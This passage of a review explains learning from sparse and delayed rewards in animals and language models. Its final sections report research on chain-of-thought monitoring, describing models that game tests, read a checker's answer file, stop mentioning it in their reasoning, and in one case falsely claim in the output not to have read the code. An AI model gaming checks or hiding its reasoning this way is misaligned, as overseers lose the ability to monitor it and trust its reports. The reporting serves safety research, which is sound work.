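A temporal-difference model reproduced this result once it had a better representation of the wait between trials. In this version, the animal is unsure whether it is early in the wait, when nothing is due, or late, when the next trial is about to start. As time passes, it becomes more confident that the trial is near, and its prediction of reward rises. The dopamine response to an odour is the jump in that prediction when the odour appears. If water can arrive unannounced at the end of a wait, the prediction is already high, so the jump is smaller. If an odour always comes first, the water is still a few seconds away at the end of the wait, so the prediction is lower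 and the jump is larger.

This result weakens the case for ANCCR but does not explain the effect of spacing, since Qian and colleagues did not vary the time between rewards. They acknowledge that, unlike ANCCR, temporal-difference models with fixed settings do not adjust to the timescale of a task. Burke and colleagues tested a temporal-difference model that represents the wait differently, which Qian and colleagues had also found inadequate. The correct theory, whichever it is, must explain why each reward produces more learning when rewards are rare.

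### Delay and habits

Delaying a reward can affect what an animal knows about its own behaviour, as well as how quickly it learns. An action is *goal-directed* if it depends on the animal knowing what the action produces and wanting that outcome now. It is *habitual* if the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

Experimenters distinguish habits from actions aimed at a reward by making the reward less attractive after training. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which they paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, then let the animals perform the trained action again without reward. Animals with only moderate training did it less, which showed that they had linked the action to that particular reward. An animal acting from habit would carry on as before.

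In *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) trained rats to press levers for food that came immediately or after 20 seconds. After six days of training, they let the rats eat their fill of one food before the test. The rats' pressing was goal-directed if the food had come immediately and habitual if it had come late.

In another experiment, Urcelay and Jonkman put rats in the chamber without the lever or food just before each training session. These rats remained goal-directed despite the delay. One explanation is that a rat waiting 20 seconds for food starts to credit the chamber instead of the lever, and that time there without food weakens this false link.

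Research on the hippocampus, which helps animals represent their surroundings, gives this explanation some support. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* reports that delaying food slowed rats' learning to press a lever, but slowed it less in rats with hippocampal damage. An animal that represents the chamber poorly may be less likely to attribute the food to it.

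Perez and Urcelay, in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions* (2025), looked for the same effect in three experiments with 290 people. Participants played stockbrokers in London and Paris, pressing one key to buy shares in one company and another key to buy shares in a second. In one city, a message confirmed each purchase at once, and in the other it came five seconds later. The experimenters then announced that one company had crashed and the other was doing better, and let people trade without further messages. People bought more shares in the successful company in the city where messages had been immediate, but about equal amounts of both in the city where messages had been delayed.

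The evidence for this difference is modest, because the money was imaginary and the planned statistical test was not significant in any of the three experiments, including one with 198 people. The result was significant only when the researchers pooled the data from all three.

When the messages came late, people were also worse at remembering which key bought which company. This is hard to explain if a delay merely makes an outcome seem less valuable, as economists and reinforcement-learning theorists usually assume. A person who cares less about a late reward should still know what produced it. Perez and Urcelay conclude that delay weakens the link between action and outcome. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that people pressed other keys during the five-second delay and lost track of which press caused which message.

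### Points that arrive one choice later

People can give late feedback too little weight even when it is clear which choice it concerns. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) asked people to choose repeatedly between two colours or patterns to earn points. Some of the points for each choice appeared immediately and the rest after the next choice, alongside the option that had earned them. Both parts counted equally towards a payment at the end of the session, so even an impatient person had no reason to prefer the early points.

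People nevertheless gave the early points 2.4 times as much weight as the late ones in the colour experiment, and 1.4 times as much in the pattern experiment. With colours, they chose correctly 88 per cent of the time when the better option gave more of its points early and the worse one gave more late. When this was reversed, they chose correctly only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The analysis included 87 people in the colour experiment and 90 in the pattern experiment.

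The bias grew with practice during the session, although people also became more sensitive to the late points. It also appeared in a group of 57 people who watched someone else make the first 63 choices before making their own, so a feeling of having caused the early points cannot fully explain it. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the early points only slightly longer than at the late ones, and those with the largest difference were not reliably the most biased.

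Cotet and colleagues think most people learn more slowly from delayed information. In a model with separate learning rates, the average rate for colours was 0.27 for early points and 0.14 for late ones. But this model cannot explain why the bias kept growing, and a model with no bias fitted about a third of the participants best.

Different brain systems may also handle early and late feedback. Cotet and colleagues cite studies in which people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum, learned poorly from immediate feedback but normally from delayed feedback. People with memory loss from damage near the hippocampus showed the opposite pattern. Yet delay did less harm to the rats with hippocampal damage, perhaps because it normally hurts rats' learning by letting something else seem to explain the food, while the patients had trouble remembering what they had chosen.

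### Persistence after rewards stop

Rare rewards also affect how long behaviour lasts once rewards end. Psychologists call the decline of a learned behaviour without reward *extinction*. In 1939, Lloyd Humphreys trained people to blink at a signal that came before a puff of air to the eye. When the puffs stopped, people who had received them on half the trials kept blinking longer than those who had received them on every trial. Many later experiments with animals working for food found the same thing, now called the *partial-reinforcement extinction effect*.

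Animals rewarded half the time keep trying longer after rewards stop than animals rewarded every time, which contradicts the simplest learning models. Suppose an animal's estimate of its reward falls by a tenth after each unrewarded trial, and the animal gives up when the estimate reaches 0.1. An animal that was rewarded every time starts with an estimate of 1 and gives up after 22 trials, while one that was rewarded half the time starts at 0.5 and gives up after 16.

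Animals used to occasional rewards take longer to notice that rewards have stopped, but this doesn't seem to be the only reason they persist. If a lever gives a reward half the time, ten presses in a row will all fail by chance about once in a thousand runs of ten. If it gives a reward one time in ten, they will all fail about a third of the time. In 1962, John Theios, working with rats, and Herbert Jenkins, working with pigeons, gave animals occasional rewards, then constant rewards, then none. The end of rewards should have been easy to notice after the constant period, but these animals still persisted longer than those that had only ever had constant rewards.

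Abram Amsel proposed that animals learn to persist when they are frustrated. An unrewarded trial frustrates an animal that expects food. If the animal continues anyway and later gets food, frustration becomes a cue to continue. In John Capaldi's theory, the cue is the memory of a recent failure, which becomes a signal that a reward may follow. His theory predicts that failures should increase persistence mainly when a success comes after them, and experiments that varied the order of rewarded and unrewarded trials broadly support this. Both theories can explain the results of Theios and Jenkins, because what an animal has learned about failure could last through a period in which every trial is rewarded.

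Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon argued instead that animals compare the time since the last reward with the usual time between rewards. An animal used to a reward every ten minutes should wait ten times as long before giving up as one used to a reward every minute, so that both give up after missing the same number of expected rewards. This fits well with the results from Burke's mice, where the time between rewards set the pace of learning. It fits less well with the results from animals that had recently received constant rewards, unless those animals were still averaging over their earlier training.

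### Which of these effects machines share

Standard language model training has no built-in rule that makes the amount learned from each reward proportional to the time between rewards. Engineers usually set the learning rate in advance, and a success counts the same whether the previous one came a minute or a day earlier.

Burke's mice learned about ten times as much from each reward when rewards were ten times rarer, so the total they learned stayed the same. GRPO comes closest to this because it gives more weight to successes that are rare within a group of attempts. In a group of a hundred attempts, each success gets a weight of 3 if ten succeed and about 10 if only one does. Each success therefore counts about 3.3 times as much when successes are ten times rarer, but their combined weight falls to about a third.

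The bias towards early information is also absent by default, because a delay in feedback alone does not change the update from a stored episode. If a trainer adds two scores together before the update, their order makes no difference.

Delay itself does not make a model's behaviour more habitual. The update changes the probability of an action without recording what outcome earned the reward. If the trainer later decides that the outcome is worthless, the weights don't change until further training, whether the original scores came early or late. A language model can still respond to a change in value if its instructions mention it, much as Perez and Urcelay's participants could respond to news of a crash.

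Extinction also works differently in animals and models. If every action starts to earn zero, the reward no longer depends on what the model does. The basic policy-gradient update then does not weaken the old behaviour on average, and GRPO makes no reward-based update at all. An animal that stops pressing a lever saves effort and can look for food elsewhere. A model's old behaviour will decline systematically only if something else scores better, for example because the trainer penalises long answers.

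## A language model graded once per answer

A language model that learns mathematics by trial and error usually gets one score for each answer. A program gives 1 if the final result matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. According to Zhang, that score covers about 500 tokens for a simple school problem and can cover more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. Checking an answer takes little time, so the feedback is hardly delayed, and the difficulty is how infrequent it is.

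### How one score changes every token

Suppose a model answers the question "How many of the numbers from 1 to 20 are prime?" four times. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives these advantages:

| Attempt | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the eight primes and answers 8 | 1 | +1 |
| Counts 1 as prime, forgets 2 and answers 8 | 1 | +1 |
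| Lists the eight primes, miscounts them and answers 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Counts 9 and 15 as prime and answers 10 | 0 | −1 |

The update makes the correct list more likely because of the first attempt and less likely because of the third, so the two effects roughly cancel. The false claim that 1 is prime appears only in the second attempt, which happened to reach the right number, so the update makes that claim more likely.

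Over many groups of attempts, the updates will usually make the model less likely to count 1 as prime, because an attempt that does so can pass only if another mistake cancels the error. For example, a tenth of such attempts might pass, compared with four fifths of the others. A single score per answer can therefore remove errors that nobody has marked. It does not systematically remove an error that has no effect on the final answer, such as a wrong explanation of why 1 isn't prime. It also strengthens an unsound shortcut that reaches the right answer more often than the model's careful working does.

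Even when every token gets the same advantage, a less likely token moves the weights further, as a rarer action did for Williams's firing unit. If the model has written "13" and gives "17" a 99 per cent chance of coming next, the gradient for the score that directly sets that token's probability is 0.01. If it opens a new line of reasoning with a word that had a 30 per cent chance, the gradient is 0.7. Most of the direct effect therefore falls on places where the model could easily have written something else.

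### The tokens that carry the learning

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested whether those places are enough to learn from. They measured the model's uncertainty at each token by its *entropy*, which is zero when the model is sure what comes next and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. In more than a million tokens of answers by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.67. The most uncertain tokens were often words that introduce or link steps in an argument, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the most certain ones tended to finish a word or a mathematical expression.

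The researchers then trained three Qwen3 models with a variant of GRPO that ignored the most predictable 80 per cent of tokens in each batch. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the most uncertain 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| 14 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| 32 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on only the predictable 80 per cent of tokens did much worse than training on the other 20 per cent, despite using four times as many tokens. Training also left most of the choice points in place. In the 14-billion-weight model, more than 86 per cent of the most uncertain positions after training had also been among the most uncertain before it. This suggests that training mainly changed what the model did at existing choice points.

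The evidence is strongest for Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1 per cent of the training problems, so the researchers had it imitate 10,000 correct answers from a Qwen model before starting the experiment. Ignoring predictable tokens still helped, but scores were so low either way that Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing.

Selecting uncertain tokens also solves only part of the credit problem. If a 20,000-token answer has 4,000 uncertain tokens, all 4,000 still share one score. The method leaves out tokens that offer little to learn, but it does not identify which of the remaining tokens led to the right answer.

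### Which weights change

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent of the weights stayed the same after more than 8,000 rounds of training. In models trained to imitate supplied text instead, only 6 to 15 per cent did.

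Nearly every layer contained some of the changed weights, so they did not form a separate module for mathematics. These weights were enough to reproduce the training. When the researchers repeated one training run but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the model scored 72.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 per cent for the original run.

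*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that part of this effect comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in a compact format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a very small change to a weight can disappear. With a check designed for this format, 36 to 92 per cent of weights appeared unchanged. Most of this apparent stability vanished when the researchers raised the learning rate, so many of the "unchanged" weights had probably moved by amounts too small for the format to record.

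The visible changes fall in similar places each time, which rounding doesn't explain. Zhu and colleagues examined five models that other developers had trained from the same starting model with different data and methods. In one typical set of weights, for any two models, 58 per cent of the positions changed in either were changed in both, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. The overlap disappeared when the researchers rearranged the starting model's weights without changing its behaviour. The locations of the changes therefore depend heavily on the starting model, so they are poor evidence of which behaviours the rewards favoured.

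Training without sparse feedback can also produce small changes. Some of the methods that Mukherjee and colleagues studied compare pairs of answers or score individual steps, and these also left most weights unchanged. Training a Qwen model to imitate its own correct answers left about 91 per cent of its weights unchanged. In all these cases, the model trains on text close to what it would have written without the training.

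Research on what the changed weights do is less advanced. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates on a few key neurons, which then respond very strongly. It also finds that accuracy rises and falls during training, and suggests that the model is trying out various shortcuts.

### Training on random scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training a model on scores with no information about which answers are correct could greatly improve its results, even though such scores should teach it nothing about mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, with GRPO and several ways of scoring, one of which gave each answer a 1 or a 0 at random with equal probability. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the MATH-500 problems.

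| An answer scored 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a random draw came up 1 | 21.4 |
| it put something in the box for final answers | 13.8 |

The random scores worked more slowly than the others, but they produced nearly three quarters as much gain as correct scores. The exact odds did not matter much, since giving answers a score of 1 with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. When every answer scored 0, nothing changed, because all the advantages were zero.

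Much of the gain came from something the model already did. In 65 per cent of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 61 per cent of the answers with code and 28 per cent of those without. The share of answers with code eventually rose to about 96 per cent when the model was trained with random scores.

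The researchers tested whether the code itself helped by making models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points without any training. It lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by about 22 points, because that model had no useful habit of solving problems with code.

The increased use of code accounts for roughly half the observed gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65 to 96 per cent would have raised total accuracy from 49.4 to about 59.5 per cent. Shao and colleagues mention less repetitive writing as another habit that training may have encouraged.

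With correct scores, the use of code also increased at first, but then gradually declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Correct scores had a clear advantage on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition held after the models had finished learning from text. On these problems, the other kinds of scoring changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

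Random scores mostly failed to help other families of models. The Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, usually improved little or got worse with them. Correct scores still helped OLMo2 considerably.

### Explanations for the random-reward result

Under the basic policy-gradient rule, the pushes from random scores cancel on average. Shao and colleagues were at first cautious about what caused the gains, but in their February 2026 revision they attribute the gains to clipping, which keeps the pushes from cancelling.

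Clipping limits both increases and decreases in a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token that starts at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping restricts only its decreases. For a token that starts at 0.1, clipping can restrict changes in both directions. Tokens that start above about 0.83 can therefore drift upwards under random scores, and the model does more of what it already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing Python.

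When the researchers prevented clipping in three ways, random scores no longer produced a reliable gain in 650 rounds of training. But individual runs varied widely, and some improved by chance even without clipping.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* challenges this account. It agrees that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable under random scores, but finds that greater predictability alone does not improve results. It proposes that random scores harm strong models less because these models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

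The benchmark may also be at fault. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each one, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On new problems that the model could not have seen, only correct scores gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internal workings of Qwen models and proposes that random and other misleading scores activate a route for retrieving stored answers, which overrides the model's general reasoning.

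Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argued that several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had made the untrained models look too weak. They compared the starting accuracies in those papers with official or standardised measurements. The original researchers found something similar in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. Adding a meaningless passage to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as training with random scores did. Some of the apparent learning may therefore have only made up for a poor prompt.

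In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and tested saved versions of OLMo2 from different stages of its initial training. In the last stage, the developers add more high-quality and task-focused text. The model solved 2.5 per cent of the problems just before that stage and 13.5 per cent shortly after it began. Neither memorised problems nor a poor prompt easily explains these results.

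Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same answers with the same random scores, in 16 pairs of runs. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. The two versions responded differently to identical answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation.

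The results also varied widely between runs. The best run took the later version from 13.5 to 80 per cent, far above the average. Random scores seem to change the model haphazardly, and when a model already has most of the necessary skill, a few of those changes happen to make that skill usable. A developer who reported only the best run would make random scores look much more effective than they are.

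In another test, the researchers replaced the problems with meaningless tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. The instruction could bring out behaviour the model had already learned, and the random scores could then happen to strengthen it.

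It is still uncertain how much clipping, memorised problems and the model's existing skills each matter. But a higher benchmark score does not show that a model learned from the information in its rewards. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control.

### What one final score costs in theory

Even accurate final scores give a learner less information than accurate scores for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much a learner loses by seeing only the final score when it learns from a fixed collection of past episodes. They assume that each step has its own score and that the final score is the sum of these.

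A single total on the forty-question test reveals little, but someone could work out the answer key from the answers and totals of many pupils who answered differently. Suppose opening A followed by ending C scores 5, A followed by D scores 3, and B followed by C scores 4. Then C is worth two points more than D, and A is worth one point more than B, so B followed by D should score 2, even if nobody has tried it.

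The method in the paper works in the same way. It chooses the step scores whose sums best fit the observed totals, then uses them to estimate how well any policy would do. Apart from constants and the allowed chance of failure, the error is at most:

(number of steps)^1.5 × √(coverage ratio × log(number of candidate scoring rules) ÷ number of episodes)

The *coverage ratio* compares how often the policy in question takes each action in each situation with how often the policy that produced the data did. It is the largest of these ratios across all actions and situations. Suppose a task has twenty yes-or-no choices, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the choices in the data were made at random. Any particular choice appears in half the episodes, so the coverage ratio is 2. Any complete sequence of twenty choices appears in about one in a million episodes. A simpler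 analysis would require data on complete sequences, but Jia and colleagues prove that data on the individual choices are enough.

They conclude that final scores are statistically no worse than step scores, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Those factors can be large. Under the formula, a task with ten times as many steps requires a thousand times as many episodes to guarantee the same accuracy.

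The guarantee is also weaker for language models than the example suggests. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The coverage ratio at the last token is therefore as large as the ratio for complete answers. This ratio stays small only if the policy writes much the same answers as the policy that produced the data.

A learner that must find good actions for itself can face a much bigger problem. For example, suppose a lock has twenty switches and gives two scores. One is the fraction of switches in the right position. The other is the fraction in the wrong position, plus one point if the lock opens. A learner that sees both scores can flip one switch at a time and open the lock in about twenty tries. A learner that sees only their sum gets exactly 1 for every wrong combination, so it can't tell which switch to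 change and needs about half a million tries on average.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of gap is unavoidable in some tasks with only two steps. The number of episodes needed grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden quantities the learner must discover if it sees a score for each step, but exponentially if it sees only the sum.

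This does not contradict the earlier result, which assumes that the data already cover the good actions. In random data from the lock, the right combination appears about once in a million episodes, so the coverage ratio is about a million and the guarantee also requires an enormous amount of data. If the right combination appeared in a tenth of the episodes, the learner would quickly find it from the final scores. Chen and colleagues also show that exploring with final scores takes only modestly more episodes than exploring with step scores when a single distribution of experience could cover what every policy under consideration does. The exponential gap arises when step scores would guide the learner towards something it almost never does by chance.

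Both papers define a good step by its contribution to the total, so a step can count as good even if its reasoning is unsound. In the prime-number example, a model that has already counted 1 as prime is more likely to pass if it forgets 2, because the two errors cancel in the count. Perfect credit assignment from the final score would therefore reward forgetting 2.

Coverage also doesn't determine how well a particular model will learn. Mao and colleagues found two saved versions of OLMo2 that each solved 3.5 per cent of their arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct scores, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best from the other 55 per cent.

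## A grader that sees only the final output

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer that the user sees. Developers read it to learn how a model got its result, such as whether it wrote a working program or tampered with the tests. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it gaming its programming tasks. They then made such a monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training improved the models, but more of it could produce models that misbehaved without showing it in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore proposed grading only the final output.

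Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) tested this advice in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and found that it does not fully protect the reasoning. When they penalised something only in the output, it also became rarer in the preceding reasoning.

### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

Suppose a model gains a point for a correct answer and loses a point if its output contains a forbidden word. The grader never sees the reasoning. The policy-gradient update nevertheless multiplies the total by the gradient for every token in the episode, including the reasoning. Leaving out the baseline, the penalty contributes:

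change in weights = −learning rate × penalty × (gradient of log π(reasoning | prompt) + gradient of log π(output | prompt and reasoning))

A penalty on the output can affect the reasoning through the reasoning's gradient. Suppose the output contains the forbidden word 80 per cent of the time when the reasoning contains it, and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The average penalties are then 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6 in favor of reasoning without the word. More data won't remove this effect, because the reasoning influences the penalty. Drori and colleagues call it *conditional feedback spillover*.

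The pressure fades if the model learns to keep the word out of its output regardless of its reasoning, because the penalty then no longer depends on the reasoning. The reward for correct answers can also outweigh this pressure. If using the word in the reasoning raised the pass rate by more than 0.6, the update would still favour using it.

The other route, *parametric feedback spillover*, comes from the gradient for the output. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so an update that makes a word less likely in one can make it less likely in the other. This route would exist even if the update gave the reasoning no credit or blame. Overlapping neurons probably caused the same kind of spillover between movements in Tang's mice.

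### Three settings

Drori and colleagues trained Qwen models in three settings, rewarding correct answers and penalising some feature of the output. They also checked the reasoning for that feature, but never used the result in training. They designed the tasks so that, to succeed, the model would need the penalised feature or the behaviour it described. If the model kept succeeding while its reasoning stopped showing the feature, the reasoning had become less informative.

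In one setting, Qwen3-8B worked on puzzles in a terminal and submitted each answer to a checking program. The researchers randomised the correct answers, so the only reliable way to succeed was to open the program's file and read the answer. In one version, the model lost reward if its output contained "verifier", the prompt's name for the file. In another, it lost reward if a second language model judged that the output talked about reading the file. Neither penalty applied to reading the file itself, so the highest-scoring policy was to read the answer and not mention it.

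The word "verifier" almost disappeared from the reasoning, although the model kept submitting correct answers. With the judge, the reasoning mentioned reading the file in about 17% of episodes without a penalty and 6% with one. In an earlier version of this experiment, the penalised model often read the code and, in the same turn, wrote in its output that it couldn't. The false statement avoided a penalty, so the update would tend to strengthen it.

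In another setting, Qwen-14B had to differentiate a polynomial and factor the result. For example, the derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2) is 3x² − 3 when expanded and 3(x − 1)(x + 1) when factored. The actual problems used polynomials of degree four to eight. When training penalized the expanded derivative in the output, the model stopped writing it in its reasoning too. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning became misleading, because a model can use the product rule to find the factors without expanding. The prompt included examples of that method, though the untrained model never used it.

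In the last setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had chosen at random. Each prompt contained a hint that revealed the answer, such as a remark attributing it to a professor. After training that penalized mentioning the hint in the output, the model still took its answers from the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning.

The penalised material can be harmless. In an early experiment by the same group, a model had to work out which objects would set off a detector, and lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. The word could disappear from its reasoning too, even though the puzzle was about a detector.

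Drori and colleagues did not need to search for conditions that produced the effect. Whenever the penalised feature became rarer in the output and the model got better at the task, the feature also became rarer in the reasoning. But the models were fairly small, the tasks were artificial, and the models mostly did not need the missing text. The group notes that its results are compatible with earlier work in which reasoning stayed visible when a model needed to write it down to solve the task.

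### Keeping the penalty out of the reasoning

The two terms in the update suggest two remedies. One is to use separate models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that reads it and writes the output. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo originally proposed this division. Because the models don't share weights, updating the face's weights can't change the mind's. But if both models receive the total reward, the mind is still rewarded for reasoning that leads the face to an acceptable output.

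The other remedy, *reward targeting*, removes that credit by using the penalty to train only the output. The reward for a correct answer still trains both the reasoning and the output. With a single model, the parametric route stays open because the output and the reasoning still share weights. Closing both routes requires using the two remedies together.

The following table compares ordinary training under the penalty with training that used both remedies. "Shown in reasoning" is the share of episodes in which the check found the penalised feature in the reasoning. All figures are approximate averages over ten runs.

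| Setting | Reward, penalty only | Shown in reasoning, penalty only | Reward, both remedies | Shown in reasoning, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, forbidden word | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Terminal, judge | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Polynomials | High | Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Questions with hints | High | Low | Near 0 | Similar to training without a penalty |

In the terminal setting, the combination kept the reasoning at least as revealing as it had been without a penalty, and it did not lower reward. In the polynomial setting, it restored most of the missing expansions.

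Combining the remedies helped least in the setting with hints. The reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero, so training failed at its main purpose. Each remedy used alone kept more of the reward but protected the reasoning less. The paper's abstract reports that task performance and the usefulness of the reasoning both improved, but they did so in only two of the three settings.

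The hint setting may be difficult because the face has to leave out something the mind has just written down. In ordinary training, the model can avoid the penalty more easily by changing its reasoning as well, but when that is blocked, the face has more to learn.

### One signal for perception and choice

Training different parts of a system separately has a parallel in the brain. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) imagines a man, Ned, whose brain learns from bad events by adjusting every connection that contributed to them, much as backpropagation does in a language model. While camping in the outback, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

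The update makes camping in the outback less appealing to Ned. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes reduce the chance of another alarm, but only the first reduces his chance of meeting a spider.

Byrnes argues that real brains avoid this mistake because the main reward signal does not train everything. Low-level vision and hearing learn by predicting what the senses will pick up next. This training does not push the visual system to stop recognising spiders, because failing to recognise one makes its predictions worse.

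Sometimes two parts of a brain need opposite signals. A young songbird has to learn which muscle movements produce a good song, so the circuits that control those movements need more reward when the song sounds better. The bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food. Practice matters most when the song is bad, so the circuits that make this decision need practice to be more rewarding when the song sounds worse. According to Byrnes, birds solve this by sending different signals to the two areas.

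A chain of thought is harder to divide up because a sentence such as "the answer is stored in this file" both records what the model has noticed and helps it decide what to do next. Shielding the reasoning from every reward would preserve the record of what the model noticed but prevent the model from learning to reason better. Reward targeting is a compromise in which rewards for correct answers still shape the reasoning but the penalty does not.

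Byrnes would also keep the reward for a task from shaping how an AI system communicates. If one reward trains a system both to design a solar panel and to report its progress to its developers, the system may learn to choose words that help the project rather than words that are accurate. Byrnes suggests giving the part that chooses the words its own reward, based only on clear and honest communication. He has no specific design for this, and warns that parts with different goals could deceive or manipulate each other.

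### Rewards that reached the reasoning by accident

Developers who try to keep rewards away from the reasoning sometimes fail. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

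During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggested a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

The fall in vocabulary probably exaggerates the fall in disclosure. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the features in the solutions, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer of the telltale words, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose by more than the total.

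In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. The result also suggests that if the comparison run still penalised shortcuts in the output, those penalties had too little effect on the reasoning to notice.

Anthropic reported a wider exposure in an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, graphical computer interface use and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Access to the reasoning does not necessarily change a score, and Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly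 affected how the model reasons.

Anthropic also identified less direct influences. Early in training, the model imitated transcripts from previous Claude models, and some of their distant predecessors had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The model's messages to users also sometimes contain text that resembles its private reasoning. Training those messages to be more user-friendly may make the private reasoning more user-friendly too, again through the parametric route.

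That influence could matter more than the error. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Redwood thinks this is mainly because Claude does not sharply distinguish its reasoning from its output, and less because of the accidents, but it describes this view as speculation.

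OpenAI made a similar mistake with several released models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5 per cent of episodes. OpenAI's tests found no clear drop in how much the models' reasoning revealed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that a grader's effect can be too small to measure and still matter over a very long training run.

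The policy-gradient update gives a rough way to estimate this. Suppose the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the total variation in reward. With small updates, ten million such episodes would change the reasoning about as much as a thousand episodes in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. Whether a thousand would be enough depends on what the training suppresses. Redwood is most concerned about the suppression of rare but important statements, such as a model mentioning a harmful goal, and a general test might not show that suppression.

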